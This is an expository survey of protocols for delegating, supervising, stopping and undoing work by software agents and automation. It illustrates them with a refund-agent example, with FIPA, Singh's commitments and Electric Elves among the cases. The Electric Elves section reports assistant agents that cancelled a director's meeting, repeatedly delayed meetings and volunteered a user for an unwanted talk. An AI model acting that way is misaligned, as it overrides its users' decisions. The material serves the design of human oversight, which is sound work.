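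The objection has less force against FIPA's protocols. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether a participant answered a *cancel* with one of the two allowed replies. The record cannot show whether the reply was true, but a delegator can often check that against other evidence, such as bank records, without knowing what the agent believed. Singh proposed instead to define messages by the public commitments they create, which others can compare with what the agents do.

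## Commitments: when an agent may withdraw and what it must report

FIPA's Contract Net attaches few consequences to breaking the commitment an agent makes when it takes on a task. If the agent later sends *failure* or the initiator sends *cancel*, neither owes the other anything for the lost work. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers proposed firmer terms. Some proposals set a penalty for withdrawing, some required partners to tell each other when a goal was no longer worth pursuing, and some treated commitments as public obligations that an outsider could check.

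### Paying to withdraw

In Smith's contract net, a manager could terminate a contract partway through and owe the contractor nothing. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, pointed out that this worked because his agents were not self-interested, so a contractor did not need compensation for lost effort. Designers of systems for self-interested agents had usually made contracts binding, so an agent had to do the work even if its machine broke down or it received a far better offer.

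A contract can instead list the events that excuse each side, but the list becomes very long if many events matter. Events that only one side can see are also a problem. If a contract excuses a refund agent when its server fails, the agent has a reason to claim a failure whenever leaving would benefit it.

Sandholm and Lesser avoided both problems by making the reason irrelevant. Their levelled commitment contract consists of a description of the work, a price, and a penalty for each side. Either side can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other, after which neither owes the work or the price. The contract therefore adds a notice of withdrawal that both sides can send and that does not need the other's consent. (Sandholm and Lesser call the delegator the "contractor" and the delegatee the "contractee", so "contractor" has the opposite meaning to Smith's.)

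To analyse these contracts, they supposed that each side may receive an outside offer after signing. Another agent may offer to do the delegator's work at a lower price, or another client may offer the delegatee more money. If each side considered only its own offer, the rule would be simple:

```
Delegator withdraws if:   outside price + delegator's penalty < contract price
Delegatee withdraws if:   outside pay − delegatee's penalty > contract price
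```

In one of their examples, the contract price is 52.5, the delegator's penalty is 26.25 and the delegatee's is 30. The delegator's outside price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the delegatee's outside pay anywhere from 0 to 110. Under the simple rule, the delegator would withdraw if its outside price were below 26.25, and the delegatee would withdraw if its outside pay were above 82.5.

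Suppose another client offers the delegatee 85. If the delegatee pays the penalty and leaves, it keeps 55, slightly more than 52.5. But if it waits and the delegator withdraws first, it can take the 85 and collect the delegator's penalty, for a total of 111.25. A self-interested delegatee may therefore wait, and the delegator has the same reason to wait.

When both sides must decide at the same moment, and both pay if both withdraw, the rule becomes:

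```
Delegator withdraws if:   outside price < contract price − delegator's penalty / (1 − q)
Delegatee withdraws if:   outside pay   > contract price + delegatee's penalty / (1 − p)

p = probability that the delegator withdraws
q = probability that the delegatee withdraws
```

Each side's threshold depends on the other's. In the example, the thresholds settle at 20.50 for the delegator and 90.24 for the delegatee, so the delegator withdraws with probability 20.5%. With an offer of 85, the delegatee expects about 64.5 if it stays and 60.4 if it withdraws, so it stays.

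This caution can hurt both sides. If the delegator has an outside price of 24 at the same time, it also chooses not to withdraw, so the contract stands and the delegatee turns down work worth 85. Ending the contract would have left them 61 better off in total. A penalty wouldn't change that total, since it only moves money from one to the other.

Even so, both sides do better on average with this contract than without it. No binding contract could suit them both, because the delegatee expects to earn 55 elsewhere and the delegator expects to pay only 50. The levelled contract lowers the delegator's expected cost to 44.94 and raises the delegatee's expected income to 59.81. More generally, Sandholm and Lesser proved that if outside offers have limits, and there is some chance that the delegator's outside price will be lower than the delegatee's average outside pay, some levelled contract is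 better for both than any given binding one. They had already argued in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* (1996) that the advantage survives manipulative withdrawals.

These results are mathematical and assume that each side knows the odds of the other's offers. The advantage can also disappear when a delegatee gives up another job to accept the contract. In a version of the model where that job is gone by the time the delegator decides whether to withdraw, penalties bring no gain if the delegatee's fallback pay is no higher than the average outside price for which the delegator would leave. A delegatee that has turned away other clients to do a long task could easily be in this position.

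The contract does not require either side to be honest about its reasons, but someone has to enforce the penalties. If both sides are supposed to decide at once but no trusted third party collects their decisions, each wants to announce last. An agent that has just received the other's withdrawal can falsely claim that it meant to stay, and so collect a penalty without paying one. Sandholm and Lesser suggested that each side send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision.

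A payment also gives the delegator no information about the work. If the refund agent withdraws after three batches, the shop receives the penalty but no list of the 150 refunds. Requiring a final report in the description of the work would not help, because withdrawal cancels everything in that description. The shop would need a separate agreement that stayed in force after the agent withdrew from the first one.

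### Telling partners that a goal is finished

While penalties are designed for parties with separate interests, joint intentions theory concerns partners who want the same result and sets rules for what they tell each other. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, argued that members of a team must be aware of and care about the status of the whole effort. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, compared a convoy with ordinary traffic. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they have no common purpose. A driver can therefore turn off without explaining why to the driver behind, but when someone leaves a convoy, the others may need to know.

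According to the theory, a team has a joint commitment to a goal when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal.
2. They mutually know that they all want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, each member either pursues it or, having privately discovered that it is over for one of those reasons, undertakes to make this known to the others.

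A belief is mutual if all the members hold it, believe that the others hold it, and so on. A goal becomes irrelevant when the reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

Under the third condition, an agent that stops pursuing the goal must still report. If the refund agent learns that the bank has closed the shop's account, it can stop trying to pay, but it must tell the shop. The delegator has the same duty, so a shop that no longer wants the refunds must say so. FIPA's 2002 definition of *cancel*, by contrast, allowed a delegator to drop its intention silently.

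The duty to report does not cover everything a delegator might want to know. An agent working at a tenth of the expected speed does not have to report its slow progress if it still believes the goal is possible.

### STEAM's rules for sending messages

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) implements the theory in a program called STEAM. Tambe had been building simulated helicopter pilots for military training, and their hand-written coordination plans kept failing. In one exercise, a commander ended an engagement and flew home without telling its company, which stayed at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the other pilots waited indefinitely for its report.

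In STEAM, the leader starts a team activity by sending a request that each member must confirm. A member that later finds a reason to end the activity must update the team's shared beliefs before dropping it. For example, a pilot that sees an enemy tank on the route broadcasts a message to terminate the flight plan. The message includes the reason, along with the tank's position and direction, because the designer has specified that the next activity, evading the tank, needs them. If the step after a refund task is to reverse any wrong payments, a designer could use the same feature to make the refund agent list the payments it has made whenever it ends the task.

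Joint intentions theory requires members to reach mutual belief, but it does not specify when they must send a message. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* contrasts STEAM with an earlier system by Jennings, whose agents reported that they had achieved a joint goal as soon as they believed it. Tambe thought that constant reporting would be expensive, and dangerous if an enemy could intercept the messages. His agents send a message only if:

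```
τ × C_mt > C_c

τ     = probability that the others do not already know
C_mt  = cost of poor coordination if they do not know
C_c   = cost of sending the message
```

The rule follows from comparing two expected values. If ending the activity smoothly is worth *B* to the team, sending the message yields *B* − *C_c*, and staying silent yields *B* − *τ* × *C_mt*.

STEAM used only low, medium and high values, but invented numbers show how the rule works. Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 1 and there is a 10% chance the other pilots have missed something. If confusion about a point on the route would carry a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for silence is 0.5, so the pilot says nothing. If failing to notice a tank would carry a penalty of 100, the expected penalty for silence is 10, so the pilot reports the tank even though the others have probably seen it.

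A pilot may also be unsure whether an event ends the activity. Tambe extended the formula to include this uncertainty and the harm of stopping the team unnecessarily. When that harm is large, the agent sends a message that warns of a threat to the goal but does not tell the others to stop. An agent that fails at its own part can send this warning, since a teammate may be able to take over. Neither Smith nor FIPA had defined a message type for problems that the team might still recover from.

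A crashed scout cannot send any of these messages, so STEAM also relies on observation. The designer specifies whether an activity needs every member's contribution or only one member's. If the scout's role was essential and the others see that it has crashed, they look for a replacement. If there is none, they conclude that the mission has failed and return to base.

Tambe tested the message rule with three teams of four simulated pilots under six conditions that differed in factors such as visibility and the cost of communication. The "balanced" team used the formula, the "cautious" team always sent messages, and the "reckless" team sent them only when poor coordination would be very harmful. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position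 even under normal conditions.

In a separate test in which helicopters carried troops, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages. Tambe acknowledged that this left room to improve the balanced team's choices. When he made the transport helicopters arrive late, the balanced team still performed properly, but the reckless team did not.

The savings depend on the values the designer enters. The shop would probably set a high penalty for any misunderstanding about payments, so the same formula would make the refund agent report much more often than a pilot passing a familiar landmark.

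STEAM also assumes a high degree of trust. The formula counts gains and losses to the whole team, so it gives an agent that would benefit from hiding its failure no reason to report it. Members accept a broadcast as part of the team's shared beliefs, so a false report could make all of them abandon a task. When subordinates disagree with the leader's choice of activity, STEAM makes them conform.

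### Commitments that others can check

Singh's social commitments are obligations that one agent has to another. They do not require a common goal or any knowledge of what an agent believes. In *Commitments for MAS*, Singh distinguishes them from the commitments in earlier AI research, which a single agent made to a belief or a plan.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as *C(x, y, G, p)*. This means that agent *x* (the debtor) is committed to agent *y* (the creditor) to bring about condition *p*. *G* is the group whose rules apply and which can settle disputes between them. In the refund case, the refund agent is the debtor, the shop is the creditor, and *G* might be an online marketplace they both belong to.

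Singh defined six operations:

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | starts a commitment | usually the debtor, for instance by making a promise or taking on a role |
| Discharge | satisfies the commitment | the debtor, by bringing about the condition |
| Cancel | revokes the commitment | the debtor, if the group's rules allow it |
| Release | frees the debtor, without counting as success or failure | the creditor or the group |
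| Delegate | replaces the debtor | the new debtor or the group |
| Assign | replaces the creditor | the current creditor, if authorised, or the group |

*Cancel* here means that the delegatee withdraws, whereas in FIPA's protocols the delegator cancels. The group's rules may forbid the delegatee from cancelling, let it cancel at will, or set a condition, such as cancelling another commitment first. A penalty like Sandholm and Lesser's could be such a condition.

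The delegator can end a commitment by *releasing* the delegatee, which cancels the obligation to do the task but does not order the delegatee to stop. If the shop releases the refund agent, the agent no longer has to pay refunds for the shop, but it has not promised to stop paying them.

Singh's account of commands is more useful for a stop order. A command presupposes that the receiver has already committed to obey, and a successful command creates a further commitment to do what was commanded. The refund agent could therefore agree at the outset to stop on request. If the shop then sent a stop message, any payment the agent ordered after receiving it would break a commitment. The payment provider's records could show the breach without anyone examining the agent's program.

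An agent can create or cancel a commitment just by sending the right message, but it usually cannot discharge one that way. Singh required an objective test of whether the promised condition holds. If the refund agent has promised to issue 50 refunds, saying that it has issued them does not discharge the commitment, whatever the agent believes. The exception is a promise to communicate. If the agent has promised to send a report after every batch, it discharges that commitment by sending the reports.

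This approach assumes that someone can see the messages and the relevant facts, and that the group has some way to deal with an agent that breaks its commitments. It does not assume that agents are honest.

Later work extended the operations. In Singh's 2019 slides, a debtor that delegates a commitment "remains ultimately responsible" for it. If the refund agent delegates the customer notices to another agent that never sends them, the shop can still hold the refund agent responsible. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which agents can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it. Suspending a commitment resembles the shop's request to hold the refunds, but it suspends the obligation to pay, and pausing the work may need a separate order.

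In the life cycle, the outcome also depends on when the debtor cancels. Suppose the refund agent promises to pay the refunds if the shop supplies a list. Cancelling before the list arrives terminates the commitment, but cancelling afterwards violates it.

### When the delegatee is destroyed

These arrangements all work best if the delegatee survives to pay a penalty, send a report or finish the job. *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments* (Noack, Marsh and Shekh, 2015) simulates what happens to contract net protocols when delegatees do not survive. The agents had to destroy stationary targets within 1,000 time steps, and the researchers ran each variation 1,000 times.

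One study compared the contract net with four variants. In the distributed version, a manager announces the task, then all the agents exchange bids and work out the same ranking, so they no longer need the manager. The extended version adds a round of provisional bids that agents can revise. The hybrid starts as an ordinary contract net and switches to the distributed version if an expected reply does not arrive. In the "simple" version, contractors do not report their results, and busy agents may bid.

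| Protocol | Tasks completed with no losses | Tasks completed when the manager is destroyed after announcing the task | Messages with 100 agents, 100 tasks and no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net | 99.97% | 0% | 19,592 |
| Distributed | 99.97% | 90.7% | 997,790 |
| Extended | 99.98% | 0% | 40,158 |
| Hybrid | 99.97% | 87.3% | 30,108 |
| Simple | 99.92% | 0% | 20,100 |

The distributed version and the hybrid could usually cope with the loss of a manager. The distributed version needed about 50 times as many messages as the contract net even when nothing went wrong. The hybrid avoided most of these extra messages under normal conditions, but sent almost as many messages as the distributed version when managers were lost.

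Under all five protocols, if an agent was destroyed after receiving a task, no other agent completed it. The extra messages in the distributed and extended versions help agents choose a contractor, but not detect its loss. In the ordinary contract net, the missing final report could have been a warning, but the simulation had no rule for acting on it.

These failures occurred even though Noack and colleagues assumed that all agents were honest and cooperative, that every message arrived, and that a single agent could complete each task. They suggested that a manager could announce a task again if it received no result within a set time, but warned that this might cause unnecessary delays. They also suggested separate monitoring agents, called sentinels, which would detect a lost contractor and reassign its task. In very dangerous environments, the sentinels might need monitoring too. They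 did not test either remedy in the simulation.

A time limit would also make social commitments easier to enforce. For simplicity, Singh's 1999 definition leaves out time. If the refund agent has promised to pay 50 customers but set no deadline, an observer cannot tell from its silence whether it has broken the commitment or has not carried it out yet.

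## Human supervision of automation: approving, vetoing, redirecting and taking over

Research on human supervision of machines started from the supervisor's needs rather than the messages that computers exchange. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Such an operator may watch for hours and then have to approve, stop or take over the work within seconds.

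### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways to control underwater vehicles and their manipulators remotely, and proposed a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The scale can also serve as a list of the messages each division requires.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do |
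|---|---|---|
| 1 | carries out what the person has decided | decide everything |
| 2 | lists the options | choose one |
| 3 | lists the options and suggests one | follow the suggestion or choose another |
| 4 | selects an action | carry it out or not |
| 5 | selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | approve |
| 6 | selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | veto |
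| 7 | acts, then always reports | read the report |
| 8 | acts, and reports if asked | ask for a report |
| 9 | acts, and reports if it decides that the person should know | read any report that arrives |
| 10 | decides whether to act and whether to report | read any report that arrives |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the agent does when the human doesn't respond. Suppose the refund agent in the earlier example announces its fourth batch while the responsible clerk is at lunch. At level 5 the agent pays nobody until the clerk returns and approves the batch, but at level 6 it pays 50 customers as soon as the time for a veto runs out. Smith's generator-style control, in which the contractor waits for permission after each report, works like level 5.

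At level 6 of the 1978 scale, the person had "plenty of time" to stop an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 revision allowed only a restricted time. A protocol that offers a veto therefore has to specify how long the veto window lasts, and the delegator has to know when it opens.

The 2000 revision also divided a task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refund agent could collect payment records and pick out likely duplicates without supervision, ask a clerk to approve the list, and issue the payments by itself. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised caution about automating the choice of action when mistakes are costly, partly because people who rarely make a decision may be slow to notice a bad one.

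Even with this division, a level leaves much unspecified. Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* explains that a level is a label for a range of broadly similar relationships between people and automation. Calling the refund agent "level 6" does not settle whether the clerk can veto a single payment or only a whole batch. The scale also treats decisions one at a time and does not cover a person pausing a job halfway through or changing its goal.

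### Adjusting a delegation in mid-task

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, developed a theory of how a delegation can change after work begins. A delegator may prescribe the actions to take, or give only a goal and leave the plan to the delegatee. The delegator also decides how closely to monitor the work and how readily to intervene. It can later revise any of these choices by taking back part of the task, adding to it, replacing it, specifying it in more detail or monitoring it more closely.

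The delegatee can make adjustments too. It might do only part of what the delegator asked, or do more, which Falcone and Castelfranchi called *overhelp*. In *critical help*, it departs from the requested plan to achieve the result the delegator wanted. In *hypercritical help*, it acts for an interest of the delegator's that the delegator had not considered.

In the refund case, an agent that gave literal help would pay all 400 refunds on the list. An agent that gave critical help might notice that 60 of those customers had been charged correctly, and leave them out. This would save the shop from its own mistake if the agent were right, but 60 customers would miss refunds they were due if it were wrong. The shop would want to hear about the change before the agent made it, or at least soon afterwards.

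### Asking, buying time and deciding

An agent that is unsure can hand a decision to a person, but the person may not answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system that assisted the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give talks. The Fridays coordinated through STEAM, Tambe's teamwork program.

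An early version of Friday learned from examples when to act by itself and when to ask its user. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the other participants sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision. This led to further failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
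- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues blamed the rigid choice between asking the human and acting alone. They proposed that an agent instead plan a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps that can pass a decision back and forth between human and agent, and buy time by changing the arrangements with other participants. In their notation, *H* gives the decision to the human, *A* lets the agent decide, and *D* makes a change such as postponing a meeting. The strategy *H(5)A* gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide.

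To compare strategies, the agent estimates the value of a decision at each time it might arrive:

```
Value = quality of the decision − cost of waiting − cost of any postponement

Expected utility = the average of these values,
                   weighted by the probability of each response time
```

The quality of a decision reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.

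Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Ten minutes before a meeting, Friday does not know whether its user will attend. Her decision would be worth 50 to the group, and Friday's guess would be worth 20. There is a 50% chance that she answers before the meeting starts, a 30% chance that she answers in the ten minutes after the start, and a 20% chance that she never answers. The group loses nothing by waiting until the start time. If she answers in the ten minutes after the start, the group loses 40 by waiting, and if she never answers, it loses 100 and gets no decision. Friday can postpone the meeting by ten minutes at a loss of 5.

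| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once (*A*) | 20 | 20 |
| Ask and keep waiting (*H*) | 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × (50 − 40) + 0.2 × (0 − 100) | 8 |
| Ask, then decide at the start time (*HA*) | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 | 35 |
| Ask, postpone, keep asking, then decide (*HDHA*) | 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × (50 − 5) + 0.2 × (20 − 5) | 41.5 |

Asking and waiting is the worst strategy here, even though the user makes the best decisions. Postponing the meeting is worthwhile as long as the penalty for doing so is less than 18. If Friday's guess were worth 45 instead of 20, Friday would do slightly better to decide at the start time than to postpone, because the user's answer would add little.

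No strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues showed that an agent should sometimes leave a decision with the user indefinitely. If the cost of waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that was right to wait at first has no new reason to stop. In simulations with random mixes of decision-makers, response times and costs, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

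Friday asked most often when the penalty for changing plans was moderate. If the penalty was small, mistakes did little harm, so Friday could decide by itself, and if it was very large, Friday could confidently rule out postponing.

The new version of Friday planned its strategies with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when their results are uncertain. Because it planned ahead, Friday favoured one long delay over many short ones, and the penalties the researchers set for rescheduling effectively prevented it from delaying the same meeting a fourth time.

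Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without asking the user. The agents never repeated the four kinds of failure listed above, but they still made small mistakes, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. The researchers were among the users and compared the new version only with its predecessor, so the results do not show how well it would suit an office outside the project.

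Users could also set constraints in advance. They could forbid Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, or require it to ask in certain circumstances, such as when the user was in their office at the time of a meeting. The planner then excluded every strategy that would break a constraint. This let users veto a kind of decision once instead of having to catch each bad decision in time.

The agents also affected their users' behaviour. Some people began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and delay the meeting.

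### Calling a play

Electric Elves let an agent choose when to involve a person. In Playbook, developed by Miller, Parasuraman and others, the person chooses how much to leave to the automation. The name comes from a sports team's book of plays. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know what it involves but still decide many of the details.

One prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator might select "Airfield Denial", which in this system includes flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After that, the operator can let the software complete the plan or keep adding instructions, such as whether the aircraft should fly in formation. According to Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a plan for several aircraft could take as few as five selections.

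Miller distinguished five ways to instruct a subordinate, and gave the subordinate a duty for each:

| The supervisor gives | The subordinate must |
|---|---|
| a goal | achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| a plan | follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| actions or states to avoid | avoid them, or report that it cannot |
| actions or states to include | include them, or report that it cannot |
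| a policy that ranks outcomes | aim for the highest-ranked outcomes |

In the refund case, what the agent should do depends on whether the shop gives it a plan or a goal. If the plan is to pay everyone on the list, the agent must pay the 60 wrong entries too. If the shop gives it only the goal of returning duplicate charges, those payments would defeat the goal. The goal also gives the agent more room to misjudge which charges are duplicates, so the shop might add an instruction to avoid any refund above a certain amount.

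The duty to report covers feasibility, so the planning software alerts the operator if a target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel. Miller expected a later version to monitor a mission in progress and report when headwinds or equipment failures threatened the plan. The prototype was for planning before take-off, and operators could specify only plans and actions to include. Its flexible instructions therefore mainly helped operators define a task well, and the harder problem of changing a task in flight remained unsolved.

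*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested changes made during games of RoboFlag, a simulation of capture the flag between two teams of robots. In three experiments, people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, which set off automated behaviour such as circling the flag to defend it, or direct robots manually from point to point.

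In the first experiment, where the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions. In the second, people performed better when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. A play that fits most situations is useful partly because the supervisor can override it when it doesn't fit.

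### Observing, predicting and directing

To override a play at the right time, the supervisor must see that it is going wrong. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, argued that designers should start from the ways in which people and machines depend on each other during a task, and identified three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task and its surroundings.
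- **Predictability:** each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Feedback messages provide observability, and control messages provide directability. Predictability is easier to overlook because it concerns what the delegatee has not yet done. When the refund agent reports that it has finished batch three, the shop can observe its progress. If the agent also announces that it will start batch four at 2:00 and check for stop messages between batches, the shop knows that a correction must arrive before 2:00.

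The requirements depend on one another. A shop that can foresee a wrong payment but not stop it can only prepare to ask for the money back. A shop that can stop the agent but gets no warning may do so too late, or so often that the agent seldom finishes anything. The requirements also apply in both directions, so the refund agent should be able to warn the shop about errors in the list.

### Temporary interventions

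An emergency stop is a poor way to correct a small problem. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes truck drivers whose automatic brakes react to cars joining a motorway just ahead of them. Some drivers switch the braking system off at such places and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it resumes and notifies the driver.

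Herrmann calls such a temporary change an intervention. It leaves the system running in the background, ready to continue, whereas an emergency stop does not. It also differs from a reconfiguration because it affects only a limited period or a single case. Herrmann recommends recording interventions, because if users keep making the same one, the system probably needs a permanent change.

The taxonomy has six levels, ordered by how much planning they require of the user:

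| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | interrupts the process or rejects a decision, until it can resume | automatic parking pauses while a group of children passes |
| 2 | takes over detailed control or changes a decision | a driver steers through a construction site |
| 3 | temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | a car drives more slowly through a scenic landscape |
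| 4 | makes such a change to find out what happens | a route planner avoids one road, to test whether this is faster in rush hour |
| 5 | changes what the system will do for a future period or type of case | a garden gets less water for several days |
| 6 | influences several connected processes and allows for side effects | appliances in a smart home wait until the sun is out |

Herrmann expects levels 4 and 5 to take more effort than a simple rule change because they depend on results that the user cannot see immediately. He derived the order of the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test it on users. In practice, a difficult takeover at level 2 might well demand more effort from a driver than a simple experiment at level 4.

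Several of the shop's messages fit this scheme. Holding the refunds is a level 1 intervention, and removing the 40 wrong entries still to be paid is level 3. The shop reaches level 6 if it has to stop the customer notices at the same time. But the taxonomy covers only work still running or decisions the user can still change, so it offers no remedy for the 20 wrong refunds customers have already received.

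Automatic resumption also suits some tasks better than others. It protects the truck driver, because driving without the braking system is dangerous. But if the shop's hold expired after an hour and nobody had corrected the list, the agent would start paying the wrong customers again. As with approvals and vetoes, the safer choice depends on what happens if the person stays silent, so a protocol that includes a hold should let the delegator choose whether the hold ends automatically or only on a further message.

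### What each control costs the supervisor

Adding controls does not always give a person more control, because someone still has to notice the problem, choose a response and follow its effects. The clearest evidence of this in the Playbook research comes from the third RoboFlag experiment, in which Parasuraman and colleagues compared eight interfaces that varied in two ways. Some offered only manual directions or only one level of automated play, while others offered a choice. Some applied each command to one robot or to the whole team, while others let the participant select a group.

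People performed better with the more flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but not when there were eight. They also reported significantly more mental work with eight robots.

One explanation is that choosing among so many options used up the attention that the extra robots needed. Furukawa, who had taken part in the experimental work, examined this explanation with a computer model of the operator in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). The model divided the work into recognising the situation, deciding and operating the controls. It simulated 60 seconds of play 1,000 times for each combination of interface and number of robots. It estimated a high workload for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots, and most of its results resembled what the participants had reported.

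This is weak support for the explanation, because Furukawa built much of it into the model. He assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options, and that operators need to intervene manually twice as often with eight robots as with four. For interfaces that applied every command to the whole team, the simulated workload was at first much lower than the participants' ratings, and came closer after he raised the assumed need for manual intervention. The explanation could account for the reported workload, but the simulation does not rule out others, such as the difficulty of watching eight robots on one screen.

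The experiments also cover only one game. In a contractor report on delegation interfaces, Perceptronics Solutions (2007) noted that there was little experimental research on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

Taking controls away can also leave supervisors with a poorer understanding of the situation. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied people who used an expert system for a navigation task. After the system failed, those who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. People kept a better understanding when the system left them some control than when it decided everything. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to people shifting from actively working on a problem to passively watching the answers. An approval step may therefore keep supervisors informed, but only if they have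 time to consider each decision. A clerk who must approve 400 refunds one by one may soon approve them without reading.

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an automated system saves people no mental work if they have to follow everything it does and why. He suggests that the terms of the delegation should determine what the system reports. For example, if a shop has told the refund agent to pay only genuine duplicates, the agent should report doubtful entries and departures from the list, but it can summarize the routine payments.

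## Workflow and robot software: cancelling, suspending and undoing long jobs

FIPA's protocol documents left the effects of cancelling an action for others to define. Engineers running long jobs in databases, business software and robots had to handle these effects, because a job stopped halfway could leave a customer charged for nothing or a robot arm holding a load in mid-air. Their protocols therefore define more precisely how a job ends and what happens to the work already done.

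### Sagas

A database transaction is a group of operations that the database applies completely or not at all. While one transaction runs, others may have to wait for the records it is using. The wait is usually a fraction of a second, but some transactions take hours or days because they use a great many records or wait for someone to enter data. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting these long transactions into sequences of short ones, called sagas, so that other transactions can run between the steps.

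If a saga fails partway, its earlier steps have already changed the database. The designer therefore pairs each step *T* with a compensating step *C*, and the database system guarantees one of two outcomes:

```
Every step succeeds:    T1, T2, ..., Tn
Step j + 1 fails:       T1, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C1
```

For example, suppose a jeweller's software handles an order for an engraved watch in four steps:

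| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a watch | return it to stock |
| 2. Charge the customer 200 | refund 200 |
| 3. Engrave the customer's name | none |
| 4. Book a courier | cancel the booking |

If no courier will deliver to the customer's address, step 4 fails and the software tries to undo the earlier steps in reverse order. It can refund the 200, but it can't remove the engraving, so the jeweller is left with a watch that nobody else will buy. The designer can avoid this loss by moving the engraving to the end. If the courier booking then fails, the software only has to refund the money and return an unmarked watch to stock. This only works for orders with one irreversible step, because two steps can't both come last.

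Compensation doesn't restore the original state exactly. The customer's bank statement shows both a charge and a refund, and another customer who found the watch out of stock may have bought one elsewhere. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the customer has closed the card account. The software then has to try again or ask a person to deal with it.

The guarantee applies to the saga as a whole, which doesn't suit the shop with the faulty refund list. If the 400 refunds were steps of one saga, the software would either complete them all or reverse every refund it had already paid. The shop wants to reverse only 20 of the 150 refunds paid so far.

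### WS-BusinessActivity: separate messages for cancelling and compensating

WS-BusinessActivity applies compensation to services that different companies run. It is a standard from OASIS, an industry standards body. Robinson (2007), in *WS-Transaction 1.1 has been committed*, announced version 1.1 as co-chair of the committee, which had started from drafts by IBM, Microsoft and other companies. A coordinator manages the outcome on the delegator's behalf, and the participants do the work. The main messages in the public review draft, OASIS's *Web Services Business Activity (WS-Business Activity) 1.1* (2006), are:

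| Message | Sender | Meaning | Required reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | coordinator | back out of unfinished work | Canceled or Fail |
| Completed | participant | all the work is done | Close or Compensate |
| Close | coordinator | the result stands | Closed |
| Compensate | coordinator | offset the finished work | Compensated or Fail |
| Exit | participant | it is leaving, and none of its work remains in effect | Exited |
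| CannotComplete | participant | it cannot finish, and none of its work remains in effect | NotCompleted |
| Fail | participant | something went wrong, and the state of the work is undetermined | Failed |

The coordinator may send Cancel only before it learns that the participant has completed its work, and Compensate only afterwards. Cancel applies while the participant still has pending work to discard. Once the participant has sent Completed, it must do no more work under the activity, and other people may already be relying on the result, so the coordinator has to ask for compensation.

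Cancel is a stronger request here than in most delegation protocols. A participant replies Canceled to report that it has cancelled all its processing, including work it had already done. If the refund agent were a single participant, it could not correctly send this reply while its 150 refunds were still in place.

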